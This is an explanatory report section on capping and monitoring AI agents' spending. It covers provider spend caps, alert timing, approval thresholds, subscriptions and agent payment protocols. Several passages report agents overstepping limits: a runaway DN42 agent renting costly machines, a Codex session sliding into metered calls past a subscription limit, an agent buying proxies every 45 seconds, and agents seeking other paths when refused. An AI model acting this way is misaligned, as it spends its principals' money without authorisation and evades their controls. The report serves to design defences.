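**Google Cloud.** Google's caps are faster because they use estimated costs at list prices instead of waiting for final billing data. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) says caps on AI services take effect within minutes. They cover the Gemini API, Google's Agent Platform, and two services for running programs, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. They don't cover rented virtual machines, so they would not have stopped an agent like the one in the DN42 case. After a cap takes effect, requests already in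 progress still finish, fixed resources keep incurring charges, and the customer pays for any spending over the cap.

When Google introduced the caps in July, a block stayed in place until somebody lifted it. The generally available version, covered in InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026), removes blocks automatically at the start of each month. That is convenient for a live application, but a runaway program that is still sending requests then can spend the whole cap again. If somebody lifts a block during the month, the cap doesn't take effect again until the next month unless the customer also raises it.

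OpenAI customers can set a monthly limit for the whole organisation or for one project, but the limit only triggers an alert unless they turn on enforcement. Once an enforced limit is reached, requests fail with status 429, which many programs treat as a temporary refusal, so a harness that ignores the specific error code could keep retrying until the next month. Anthropic's gateway also returns 429 but adds a marker that means programs should not retry. Anthropic's ordinary API returns status 400 and the time when access will resume, according to Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026).

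Anthropic's API customers can cap monthly spending for the whole organisation and for each workspace. The organisation's cap matters even if every workspace has one, because some usage may not count towards a cap on the default workspace, including sessions of Managed Agents, which Anthropic hosts. Companies on the Claude Enterprise plan can use Anthropic's *Spend Limits API* to set monthly limits for individual members, who can ask an administrator for a higher limit.

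The company's gateway can apply daily, weekly and monthly caps together. If its spending database doesn't respond within two seconds, the gateway lets requests through by default. A company can set it to refuse them instead, which is safer for agents running overnight but means a database fault causes an outage.

Azure has a spending limit that stops services when a subscription's included credit runs out, but it isn't available to pay-as-you-go customers, who have the most to lose. A reply in *how to stop active resources using code when costs exceed budget* (2025), a thread on Microsoft's support site, explains how they can build something similar by having a budget alert start a script that shuts down virtual machines. The script has to wait for the alert, and some services can only be deleted or made smaller, not stopped. For model use, Bertram (2026), in *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents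 from Blowing Your Budget*, recommends a token limit at the gateway, which takes effect without billing data.

### A limit and a wallet that did not stop spending

The Codex user had a $600 monthly limit on the OpenAI account, but July's bill came to $812.47. According to *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, the user had also set alerts at 80% and 100% of the limit and capped automatic recharges at $600 a month. During the incident, the account charged the card $114.99, $110.74 and $103.52. These three recharges total $329.25, well below the recharge ceiling.

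The $600 limit was probably a soft cap at the time. OpenAI's project caps rejected requests in May 2024, when Willison (2024) welcomed them in *Managing your work in the API platform with Projects* as protection against accidental bankruptcy. OpenAI later removed the hard limits. A customer reports in *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that support staff confirmed the limits now only triggered notifications and the documentation was wrong.

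Baker dates OpenAI's removal of API budget limits to 2026, but ea016 had complained about it by October 2025 in *OpenAI removed budget limits from their API, you can only get warnings*. Baker says the limits returned on 22 July 2026, three days after the Codex session's paid calls. A principal with an old limit should therefore check whether the option to enforce it is on, and test enforcement with a very small limit on a spare project.

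Automatic recharge can have the same effect as having no cap. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) retells a *Fortune* report about Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing company Maxio, who gave an agent a prepaid wallet that bought another $1,000 of credit whenever it ran out. The agent spent about $1,000 over the weekend before Jenkins found out.

With recharge on, an agent can spend up to the starting balance plus all the recharges the account allows. A $1,000 wallet that can recharge three times puts $4,000 at risk, and if recharges are unlimited, the possible loss has no fixed maximum. Jenkins was relaxed about the loss and considered the agent's efficiency worth an occasional surprise. That is reasonable for someone who can afford it, but a principal who wants a fixed maximum should turn recharge off for any account an agent uses.

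### Should hard caps be the default?

In *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, Willison (2026) argues that services which charge by use should, by default, cut customers off at a set amount. Agents have made it much easier for people, including those with little experience of cloud bills, to create programs that call paid services. A warning email doesn't help a customer who is asleep while a program runs up several thousand dollars in charges. Willison would let customers remove the cap by ticking a prominent box that makes them responsible for the later charges.

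A hard cap can take a working business offline. A shop might hit its cap on its busiest day, for example, and lose sales because customers see an error page. OpenAI warns that its hard limits can interrupt live services, and AWS recommends its project limits mainly for experiments and learning. Willison argues that most businesses and individuals would still prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000.

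That is surely true of someone running a hobby project, but for a shop that takes $2,000 an hour, an eight-hour overnight outage would cost more than the bill. This is mainly an objection to caps that are too low or that stop the wrong things, and the shop can choose a higher cap if the default is adjustable. Vercel, which hosts websites, now pauses a customer's live sites by default when spending reaches the set amount, according to its *Spend Management now pauses production deployments by default*.

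#### Separate accounts for agents

A company can avoid most of the conflict by keeping agents and live services in separate accounts or projects. A low cap can then stop an agent without taking those services offline. The Codex user couldn't have capped the agent separately through the Gemini key, because the live application used the same key and a hard cap would have cut off both.

*Runaway Agent Issue*, a complaint about Amazon's service for running agents, describes the same problem with a shared cloud role. The customer stopped a runaway agent by removing the role's permission to call the model. The change took effect in 30–60 seconds, but it also broke every other session that used the role. If each agent had its own role, the customer could have stopped only the runaway one.

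#### A reserve for saving work

A cap can also waste money by ending a run before the agent has saved anything. The harness can prevent this by keeping part of the budget for a final save. For example, with a $20 budget, it might block new work once the agent has spent $16.50 and allow only calls that save progress or report what remains. The last $3.50 would cover even the $3.28 maximum in the earlier example. Any cap at the provider should be higher than the harness's $20, or the provider might reject the final call.

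Saving after every step is better still, since ordinary software can write the files and the record of completed tasks without using the model. A stopped run can then resume from the last saved step. AWS also recommends slowing agents down as a daily budget runs low, so that busy but healthy work can continue, and cutting off only sessions that exceed their own limits.

#### Pausing without deleting data

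A customer who fears losing data will hesitate to turn on a cap. Google's caps block new requests and leave data and resources in place. AWS keeps a paused project's data but deletes it permanently if the customer does nothing for 90 days.

AWS's optional early controls also "pause" different resources in different ways. If a virtual machine is among the most expensive resources, AWS copies its disks and then terminates it. If reserved capacity for a custom AI model is among them, AWS deletes the capacity and the model's trained weights, and the customer has to train the model again. Customers who reach Azure's limit also lose some settings, such as network addresses, according to Microsoft's *Azure spending limit*.

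Storing data costs money, so a spending cap that leaves all the data in place can't reduce the bill to zero. A small storage allowance is usually much cheaper than rebuilding what the agent made.

### Limiting what the agent can buy

Restrictions on the agent's credentials can prevent expensive actions. They take effect when the agent makes a request, so billing lag doesn't delay them. They also lower the agent's maximum spending rate, which reduces how far it can overshoot any cap that takes effect more slowly.

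Machine size is a good first thing to limit. InfoQ recommends giving each agent its own cloud account with a policy that denies large machines, which would have blocked the ones in the DN42 case. The account also needs a limit on the number of machines, because an agent could otherwise rent hundreds of small ones. If an account allows five machines at 5 cents an hour each, they cost at most 25 cents an hour in total, so an eight-hour delay costs $2 instead of $2,180. The policy should cover other services too, since the DN42 agent also created load balancers, and outsiders tried to run up its charges for network traffic.

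Limiting which models a key can call matters for the same reason. The small agency with the stolen keys normally paid Amazon $10 to $15 a month and expected its chatbot to cost under $100. The attackers used more expensive models and ran up $14,000 in charges in a day. The stolen keys would have been much less useful to them if they had worked only with the chatbot's own model.

An expiring credential limits how long an agent can keep starting new things. At the DN42 rate, a one-week key could allow about $45,700 of spending, while a one-hour key could allow $272. The harness can renew a short-lived credential while the run is healthy and stop renewing it when something looks wrong. Machines the agent has already started need their own shutdown times.

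The agent's credentials must not include permission to change the caps. Google, for instance, has a separate permission for configuring spend caps, and anyone who has it can lift a block. An agent that works around errors, as Codex does with failed connections to GitHub, might well lift a cap too.

Restrictions like these have to be set before the run, when the principal may not know what the job will need. Kelly points out that they can't be used to decide whether one borderline action should wait for a person while the rest of the work continues.

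## Alerts that arrive in time

A spending cap has to leave room for ordinary work, so an agent can waste a lot of money before reaching it. An alert can bring in a person earlier, but it only helps if it arrives while they can still prevent some of the waste.

### Four signals of the same runaway run

The most common kind of alert watches the share of the budget used. Suppose a principal has a monthly budget of $600, an alert at 80% ($480) and normal spending of $10 a day. After three days, with $30 spent, an agent starts a run that costs $20 an hour. Ignoring the ordinary spending, the alert fires after

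($480 − $30) / $20 = 22.5 hours

If the same run started after 29 days, with $290 spent, the alert would fire in 9.5 hours. The delay depends on both how much of the budget is left and how fast the agent is spending.

A *spending-rate alert* tracks only how fast money is spent. Normal spending of $10 a day is about 42 cents an hour, so an alert set at five times the usual rate fires when an hour's spending passes $2.08. The new run reaches that amount in about six minutes.

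*Anomaly detection* learns the usual pattern from past spending and flags departures from it. By default, AWS's Cost Anomaly Detection alerts customers when spending exceeds the expected amount by at least $100 and 40%. The pattern can also be measured in units other than dollars. *Real-Time Spend Governance for Amazon Bedrock with an Autonomous Spend Agent*, a guide on AWS's community site, gives the example of an application that makes 22 tool calls per request instead of its normal three.

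An *action-based warning* fires when an agent does something that will cost money later, such as starting a large machine. The table compares the four, assuming the $20 an hour is the rent on such a machine.

| Alert | Fires, fresh data | Run's cost by then | Fires, day-old data | Run's cost by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of budget | 22.5 hours | $450 | 46.5 hours | $930 |
| Five times the usual hourly rate | 6 minutes | $2 | 24.1 hours | $482 |
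| $100 and 40% above expected | 5 hours | $100 | 29 hours | $580 |
| Launch of a large machine | About 5 minutes | $2 | Uses no billing data | – |

With day-old data, the rate alert fires later than the simple budget alert does with fresh data. But the delay can be shorter. Huawei Cloud's *How Often Is a Budget Updated?* (2024) says that budgets and their alerts update hourly.

A rate alert set at $2.08 an hour could go off during one ordinary run, since the 50-turn run on Fable 5.2 from earlier sections costs about $2.65. Raising the threshold to $10 an hour would prevent that and still catch the $20-an-hour run within half an hour.

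A rate alert also misses gradual overspending. An agent that spends at four times the usual rate never triggers it, but costs $1,200 a month, twice the budget. The 80% alert would catch that on the twelfth day, so both alerts are worth having. A single budget threshold isn't enough, because AWS sends an alert for actual spending only once per budget period. If one run triggers the 80% alert early in the month, a second run won't trigger it again. AWS can also send alerts based on forecasts, but it needs about five weeks of data to make them.

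### Why logs of actions are faster than bills

A cloud provider can record an action as soon as it receives the request. Working out the charge takes longer, because the provider has to measure usage, convert it into billing units and apply prices and discounts. CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests, usually delivers an entry within about five minutes, though AWS doesn't guarantee this. The cost of the request may take a day to appear.

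AWS lets customers write rules that respond to these log entries. A warning about large machines would work like this:

1. The agent asks AWS to launch a machine.
2. CloudTrail records the request, including the credential the agent used and the type of machine.
3. A rule checks the type against a list of expensive ones.
4. If it matches, the rule notifies a person or starts a script that blocks further launches and stops the machine.

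InfoQ recommends setting up such alerts before giving an agent its first credential, and covering both single machines and templates that create whole systems. In the DN42 case, either alert could have fired at the first launch. At that run's average rate of $272 an hour, five minutes cost about $23.

Action logs work less well when each action is small and normal. An alert on every model call would be useless, since an agent working normally makes hundreds. Token counts are more useful, and Bedrock can record them in a separate log if the customer turns it on. Software can then multiply the counts by the token prices to estimate the cost before the bill arrives.

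*How to enforce per-user spending limits on Amazon Bedrock*, another guide on AWS's community site, describes billing data as exact but about an hour late, and the token log as available within seconds but only an estimate. An hour seems optimistic, since AWS promises only that billing data updates at least once a day. The guide's sample code has one price for input and one for output but none for cached text, so its estimate could be well off for a long agent run, where most of the input comes from the cache.

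Some charges also arise without any action by the agent, such as charges for the network traffic that outsiders tried to run up in the DN42 case. The log has to come from the provider, because an agent's own log may omit calls made by programs it started.

### The $14,000 and $30,000 AWS bills

Attackers ran up the $14,000 charge at the small agency described earlier by copying access keys from one of its rented machines and using them to call Claude models on Bedrock. Although a runaway agent didn't cause the charge, the case shows how quickly model charges can build up, because the attackers could start spending without setting anything up.

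The charge averaged $583 an hour. AWS Budgets updates every 8–12 hours, so the attackers could have spent $4,700 to $7,000 between updates. According to InfoQ, the agency learned of the theft from its card, not from AWS. InfoQ suggests setting anomaly detection to monitor only Bedrock to shorten the delay, but another customer found that this did not work for Claude before August 2026.

That customer ran experiments with Claude on Bedrock in April. Finout's *What the Latest AI Cost Disasters Are Teaching FinOps Teams* (2026) reports that the customer had set up Cost Anomaly Detection with AWS's default thresholds of $100 and 40%. Thirty days later, the invoice included $30,141.33 for Bedrock, and no alert had arrived. The customer had also used up $8,026.54 in promotional credits. Finout, which sells a competing tool, mentions only experiments, so this may not have been a runaway agent either.

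There was no alert because, according to the documentation, AWS bills for Claude on Bedrock through its marketplace, and Cost Anomaly Detection did not cover marketplace products. AWS told customers to use a budget alert for those charges. Even for the services Cost Anomaly Detection covered, AWS promised only to detect unusual spending within about 24 hours and send a message, and the tool does not stop the spending.

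It also needs ten days of history before it can detect anomalies in a new service. Including credits, this customer's use averaged about $1,270 a day, which would have come to about $12,700 before detection could begin. If an agent overspends from its first day, that history may also make overspending look normal.

On 19 August 2026, AWS extended the service to Claude and other outside companies' models on Bedrock, with no set-up required. A principal trying a new model still needs an alert at a fixed dollar amount, which works without any spending history. That alert should count spending before credits are subtracted, which AWS Budgets allows. If use had been even, the credits in this case would have hidden the first six days of spending.

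Barking Iguana's *Flash Card*, a study aid for an AWS exam, recommends three layers of monitoring for Bedrock: a token alarm that responds within minutes, anomaly detection that responds within a day, and a monthly budget. For an agent that can spend $583 an hour, only the token alarm is fast enough to save most of the money.

### Tracing the spending to one agent and one task

If an alert gives only total spending, somebody still has to work out what to stop. Devan (2026), in *Postmortem*, illustrates this with a fictional incident based on patterns at real companies. Nine services share one account, one credential and one model. At 11 p.m., a nightly job that summarises support tickets starts running with a stricter prompt for reviewing drafts. The reviewer rejects most of the drafts, and each rewrite adds the previous draft and the reviewer's notes to the conversation. A cost alert arrives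 at 7:40 a.m., after daily spending has tripled. Finding the cause takes another 2 hours and 14 minutes. Devan thinks it would have taken about five minutes if the model calls had been labelled.

Labels would not have made the alert arrive any earlier. The job ran for six hours instead of its usual 40 minutes and had finished by about 5 a.m. An alert at twice the normal running time would have fired at 12:20 a.m., before most of the waste.

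AWS has added several ways to trace spending this year. Since April, it has let customers divide Bedrock costs by user and cloud role, according to *Amazon Bedrock now supports cost allocation by IAM user and role* (2026). In May, it extended labels on individual model calls to more of its interfaces, according to *Amazon Bedrock expands support for request-level usage attribution* (2026). A harness could give each agent its own role to separate the costs, and label each call with its task, which would then appear in the token log. In June, AWS added a tool that connects an unusual cost to the recorded actions behind it, which saves time after an alert but doesn't make the alert arrive sooner.

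Labels need testing before the agent starts real work. *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs*, also on the community site, warns that a new label doesn't appear in AWS's cost tools until something carrying it has incurred a charge, so a principal can't select it for a budget until then. The guide recommends spending a few dollars under the label first, and setting a $1 limit on a test profile to check that the whole chain works.

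### Who gets the alert and what they can do

The alert should go to somebody who can tell whether the spending is expected. By default, AWS emails a daily summary of anomalies to the account owner's address, which may be an inbox nobody reads. To get immediate alerts, the customer must set up a separate notification channel.

Jamf, a company that makes software for managing Apple devices, sends the warning to the engineer whose agent is spending the money. *Tokenomics at scale* (Chandapillai, Persson, Mettu and colleagues) describes the system. Every 15 minutes, a program calculates each engineer's spending for the day from Bedrock's logs. At 80% of the daily budget, the engineer gets a message and loses access to Claude Opus, the most expensive of the three models in the example. At 100%, the engineer also loses access to Claude Sonnet, but can still use the cheaper Claude Haiku until the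 budget resets the next day.

This lets people keep working, but Haiku has no cut-off, so a runaway agent that switches to it could continue all day. An unattended agent needs a limit on the cheap model as well. Jamf's system sensibly applies the highest rate it has on record to any model without a listed price, so use of a new model still counts toward the limit.

The recipient of an alert also needs a working way to stop the spending. AWS can replace machines that a customer stops in an automatically managed group, so it advises customers to also remove the group's permission to launch new ones.

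#### When nobody answers

An emailed budget alert does little good if it arrives while the user is asleep. In *URGENT*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes a night in March 2026 when they got an alert at 2:59 a.m. that an app had reached 90% of its budget, and another at 5:26 that it had reached 100%. Google suspended the service at 7:12. The user slept through all of this. The bill was only £127.70, and the user disputes that the recorded activity took place, but nobody could check it while it was happening.

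Larger bills have built up overnight too. Tom's Hardware reports that a Google Cloud customer with a $7 budget woke to a bill of about $18,000 after an attacker used a forgotten public key.

Software should therefore stop the run if nobody replies in time. The principal can work out how long to wait from the further loss they would accept:

longest wait = acceptable further loss / spending rate

If the principal would accept losing another $50, the harness can wait 2.5 hours for an answer about a run that costs $20 an hour. At the rate in the stolen-key case, it can wait only about five minutes. Any billing lag uses up part of this time. If the lag is longer than the wait, the harness should stop the run as soon as the alert fires and ask the principal afterwards.

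The guides for Bedrock stop spending automatically by adding a rule that denies model access to one user or role. AWS has since announced a built-in alternative. Ross Kelly (2026), in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*, reports that Bedrock Gateway will let administrators set dollar limits for users and groups, and block spending by those who reach their limit. If an administrator has to apply the block by hand, it won't help much at night.

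### False alarms

An automatic stop can also end healthy work. In July 2026, a failed update to AWS's billing system inflated customers' cost estimates for about a day and a half, in some cases to more than a quadrillion dollars. The false figures set off budget and anomaly alerts. They did not affect actual bills, but N2WS's *AWS’s Billing Bug* reports that some teams panicked, deleted resources and took their own services offline. (N2WS sells backup software, so the story suits its business.)

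AWS's alarm detected the error within eight minutes, according to the status report that The Stack (2026) reproduces. But it did not stop the faulty estimates or notify AWS's engineers, who learned of the problem from customers more than four hours later.

A quadrillion-dollar estimate is obviously wrong, but The Stack notes that some customers saw plausible increases. A harness can check such a figure against its own count of tokens and running machines. If the figures don't match and the possible loss is large, the harness should pause the agent and save its work, since a person can resume the agent later.

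Most false alarms have an ordinary cause, such as a large job the principal wanted. Jamf's administrators can raise an engineer's limit for a set period, and the system records who approved the increase and when it expires. A temporary increase is safer than switching the alert off for a busy week, because somebody may forget to switch it back on.

People learn to ignore alerts when too many are false. If a company has 50 agents and each causes one false alarm a month, then in a month with one runaway agent, only one of the 51 alerts is real. The company could send minor warnings in a daily summary and save phone calls for runs that could spend more than the principal can afford before morning.

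## Approval thresholds, purchases and subscriptions

An *approval threshold* is the amount or kind of spending at which the agent must ask its principal before buying, whereas an alert notifies someone only after spending has started. If the threshold is too low, the principal has to keep answering questions about 30-cent charges, and if it is too high, the agent asks too rarely to prevent much unwanted spending.

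### When a question is worth asking

Let A be the price of a purchase, p the probability that the principal doesn't want it, and c the cost of interrupting somebody to ask. If the agent buys without asking, the expected loss is p × A. Asking prevents that loss but costs c, so it pays when

p × A > c, or A > c / p

Suppose an interruption takes two minutes of somebody whose time is worth $60 an hour, so each interruption costs $2. If one purchase in twenty is unwanted, the approval threshold is $2 / 0.05 = $40.

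This assumes that an unwanted purchase loses its whole price and that the person asked always judges correctly. Let L be the share of the price that the principal can't get back, and q the share of unwanted purchases that the person catches. Then asking pays when

A > c / (p × q × L)

If the seller refunds half the price, the threshold doubles to $80. If the person also misses half the unwanted purchases, it doubles again to $160. (Wrongly refusing a useful purchase has a cost too, which would raise the threshold further.)

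The cost of an interruption also varies. An agent that asks at 3 a.m. may wait five hours for an answer. If it is renting a $20-an-hour machine in the meantime, the interruption costs $102 and the threshold rises to $2,040. Shutting down the machine or giving the agent other work until the answer arrives would be better, and brings the cost back to about $2.

The probability, p, varies most. It might be 0.5% for a supplier the principal has used for years, which gives a threshold of $400, and 20% for an unknown seller, which gives $10. A single threshold will therefore be wrong for most purchases.

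### Small purchases and new kinds of charge

An agent can spend a great deal without making a single large purchase. Valiukas, in *The $3,400 mistake*, retells a Reddit post about an agent that collected data from websites. It met a captcha it couldn't solve, assumed the site had blocked its address, and bought access to a new paid proxy server every 45 seconds for 14 hours. The bill was $3,400. Each charge was $2 to $5, and the bank's fraud detection flagged none of them. (Valiukas sells automation services, and the story rests on one anonymous post, but the figures are consistent: 1,120 purchases at about $3 each.)

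A $40 threshold on each purchase would never have applied. If the harness instead required approval for any purchase that would take total spending since the last approval above $40, this agent would have to ask before its fourteenth purchase, after about ten minutes. The total is the right amount to test here because the purchases all came from the same mistaken belief, so the principal would have wanted all of them or none.

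Tiny payments may become normal for agents. The x402 protocol lets agents pay for individual web requests. By April 2026, it had handled 165 million transactions worth about $50 million, an average of roughly 30 cents each, according to Coinbase figures cited in Spark's *x402*. With payments of that size, an agent that asks for approval each time it has spent another $40 would ask about once every 130 payments.

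The total spending limit has to cover all payees together. If an agent may spend $100 with each payee, every new payee lets it spend another $100. The payment company Dakota prevents this by refusing to add a payee to an agent's permission unless the permission also has an overall ceiling.

An agent should ask before making some charges, whatever the amount. The law firm Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, recommends a pause for unusual merchants, atypical amounts and new payment methods. A payment to a new payee is more likely to be a mistake, and approving it can lead to later payments. The agent should also ask before starting a new form of billing. The Codex session's calls to the metered API cost about 24 cents each, far below any sensible threshold, but the first one moved the job from a fixed fee to an open-ended bill. Irreversible charges, such as a non-refundable ticket,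 also need approval because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards.

These rules don't have to produce many questions for the principal, because the harness can store the answers. Once the principal has approved a seller, the harness only needs to check the amount. It needs to store more about refusals than about approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another path when denied permission. If the principal refuses a $50 dataset, the agent may find a similar one elsewhere for $35. The harness should therefore record the kind of item the principal refused to buy, as well as the specific call.

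### Subscriptions

A subscription at $30 a month passes a $40 threshold. If nobody notices it for eight months, it costs $240. The harness should compare the threshold with the whole commitment:

commitment = set-up fee + monthly price × M

where M is the minimum term or the number of months before somebody would notice and cancel, whichever is longer. A 12-month contract at $30 a month is a $360 purchase on the first day. A plan that the principal can cancel at any time, and that somebody reviews every month, is a purchase of $30 to $60. Regular reviews therefore reduce both the possible loss and the number of subscriptions that need approval.

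Small recurring charges can last a long time. In another of Valiukas's stories, a user built a dashboard after two surprise API bills and found an agent that cost $60 a month, or $720 a year, and did nothing except signal that it was still running.

Free trials are the clearest case for applying the approval threshold to the commitment, because the price on the day is zero. The harness should compare the price after the trial with the threshold. Some services let a customer cancel immediately and keep the trial until it ends, and an agent should do that whenever it can. Otherwise the harness needs to schedule the cancellation for a few days before the trial ends, because the agent will probably have finished its run by then, and check afterwards that no charge was made. The agent should also find out how to cancel before it subscribes, because it can't cancel by itself if that takes a phone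 call or a login that only the principal has.

An agent's request for approval of a subscription should give the renewal price, the renewal date and the way to cancel, because the principal may otherwise never see these terms. Retailers generally have to make sure that consumers understand cancellation rights and return policies, but according to Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur*, it's unclear whether telling the consumer's agent is enough.

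An agent may also start a run with no record of what earlier agents bought, so two agents can easily subscribe to the same service. The remedy is a single register, kept by the harness, that lists every recurring charge with:

- the seller, the account name and the card it charges
- the task it serves and the person who approved it
- the price, the next billing date and the end of any trial or minimum term
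- the steps for cancelling it

The harness checks the register before each new sign-up and treats a renewal at a higher price or for a longer term as a new purchase. Somebody should also compare the register with the card statement every month, because the register may not include subscriptions bought by programs the agent wrote.

Scheduled payments should count against the budget for the period in which they fall due, which is how Dakota treats them. An agent with a budget of $100 a month and three $30 monthly subscriptions starts next month with $10 left to spend.

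### Approving without reading

All of this depends on q, the share of unwanted purchases that the person catches, and figures for other kinds of approval are discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfectly careful person would approve 95% of requests if one in twenty were bad. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced the text of one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

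If people caught unwanted purchases at those rates, the $40 threshold would have to rise a good deal:

| Share of unwanted purchases caught | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 100% | $40 |
| 17% | $235 |
| 13.6% | $294 |
| 5% | $800 |

A low threshold can therefore defeat its purpose, because it produces more questions and people read each one less carefully, until the questions are no longer worth the interruption. People may judge purchases better than these figures suggest, because "$240 to a new seller" is easier to understand than a line of code, and the testers had no money of their own at stake. The experiment also supported a product decision Anthropic was announcing, to replace most prompts with an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

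Many people stop answering prompts altogether. In the same report, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. In an earlier Anthropic study, covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The increase could reflect growing trust, but the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also approved repeatedly out of habit, tiredness and pressure to deliver.

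*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the approval prompts gave the user too little information, for example by naming a script without explaining what it would do. A prompt to approve running a program that makes paid calls has the same defect.

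One experiment found that rules set in advance can weaken protection against agent overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on automatic review, and a third first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, including spending money.

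The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, and 14.5 points less than automatic review. This was partly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. The 140 rules imply 35 people in that group, who faced 245 overreaching actions. Of those, 148 went through, 133 of them with a person's approval. The experiment shows that fewer prompts don't automatically lead to more careful answers, but it doesn't isolate why people who saw fewer prompts approved more of the bad ones, because Yan compared three whole designs.

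An approval threshold is also an "ask" rule, so it has the same weakness. The harness can reduce it by settling more cases without a person. It can refuse outright what the principal would never want, allow cheap purchases from known sellers, and have an automatic reviewer check the rest against the task, leaving only a few for the principal. The remaining prompts should state the total commitment, what the task has spent so far, whether the seller is new and whether the charge is refundable. (*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action can be undone.)

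### Permission to spend up to a stated sum

A principal can grant one bounded permission for a whole task instead of answering a yes-or-no prompt for each purchase. For example, the agent may spend up to $200 on company filings for a report, from four named sellers, by Friday, with no subscriptions. Suppose the task takes 60 purchases of $3 each, and each approval request costs the principal $2 in interruption. Approving every purchase would cost $120 to supervise $180 of spending, while granting one permission would cost $2 and limit the loss to $200.

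In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, one participant proposed that Codex ask before moving from a subscription to metered calls, and that the answer authorise a limited sum for the task. The user agreed because they thought people would soon click through a plain confirmation without reading it. They were willing to let an agent spend money, but did not want it to make the decision to spend.

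Some indirect evidence suggests that people take broader questions more seriously. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans are also easier to disagree with, so the gap doesn't prove that people read them more carefully. Still, a bounded permission resembles a plan, and the user sees it at the start of a job, before answering 50 other prompts.

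The approved sum should be based on records of similar jobs. Because the same job can easily cost twice as much from one run to the next, about twice the usual cost is a reasonable first limit. When the agent reaches that limit, it should stop, report what it has bought and ask for more money. The principal should be able to afford to lose the whole sum, because the agent can still waste all of it without breaking the terms of the approval.

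The permission also fails if the agent can pay in a way that bypasses it. The Codex user pointed out that a better prompt in Codex would not have stopped the separate programs that made the paid calls. The limit has to apply to the credential, through a key with its own cap or a wallet that holds only the approved sum.

### What agent payment systems can verify

Several payment systems now let a principal express a bounded permission in a form that sellers can check. The most detailed is Google's Agent Payments Protocol, known as AP2. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present sees the final cart and signs two *mandates*, one for the purchase and one for the payment. A user who will be away signs limits instead:

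1. The agent repeats back what it thinks it should buy, and drafts the limits.
2. The user approves them on a screen run by ordinary software, because a language model could misstate them.
3. The agent finds a seller and assembles a cart, which the seller signs.
4. The agent signs mandates for that exact cart with its own key.
5. The seller checks the cart against the user's limits. The company that holds the payment details checks the payment against them, and releases a payment credential for that checkout only.

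According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the limits can include a price range, a list of payees, a date range, a total budget and a schedule. A user could permit a $30 monthly subscription from one named seller, with at most 12 payments and a total of no more than $360. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that a seller unsure whether it can meet the request can require the user to come back and confirm.

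A signature proves that nobody has altered the limits, but to enforce a budget or a maximum number of payments, somebody also has to keep a running tally of earlier payments. Farigate, a small vendor of software that checks agents' payments, records both limits but doesn't yet enforce them. Software could also misread a limit's units, because AP2's documentation defines the price range in whole cents but gives a maximum of 100.50 in one of its examples. Software that assumed dollars would read a $200 limit, written as 20000, as $20,000.

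The protocol also can't establish that the user wanted what the mandate describes. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) points out that product listings, tool results and messages from other agents shape a mandate before anyone signs it, and that the signatures don't cover them. If something misleads the agent then, a purchase the user didn't intend can pass every later check. The researchers built their own test system because no complete public deployment existed.

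Like a single-use card number, a payment credential that works for only one checkout stops a seller or thief from charging again, which makes it useful for free trials. It doesn't show whether the purchase was sensible, and a subscription contract may remain in force even if the renewal charge is declined.

x402 is simpler and suits small payments for data or API calls. The agent requests a page, the server replies with a price, and the agent's wallet signs a payment and sends the request again. As Base's *Pay for services with x402* describes, this needs no subscription or API key. x402's *Payment Schemes* lists a fixed price, a maximum from which the seller charges only actual use, and a method for combining many tiny payments. The maximum works like the reservations described earlier, and a wallet with $50 in it can't pay out more than $50. But the protocol covers only how the two sides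 agree on a payment. Nevermined, which sells payment software, notes that spending controls depend on the systems built around it. Nothing in a valid payment shows that the agent needed the data.

Card networks are building their own records of consent. Mastercard and Google's Verifiable Intent combines the consumer's verified identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards. The consumer confirms the instructions with a biometric check. Goodwin says Visa requires the company that provides the agent to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. These schemes can show what the consumer agreed to, but not how to interpret a vague instruction.

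These systems also apply only to payments made through them. The DN42 agent rented machines on an existing cloud account and the Codex session used existing API keys, so neither went through a checkout where a seller could have asked for a mandate.

### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

In the United States, a principal can't usually escape a contract just because an agent made it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted, recognises contracts made by "electronic agents". *Section 14* of the Massachusetts version recognises these contracts even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms.

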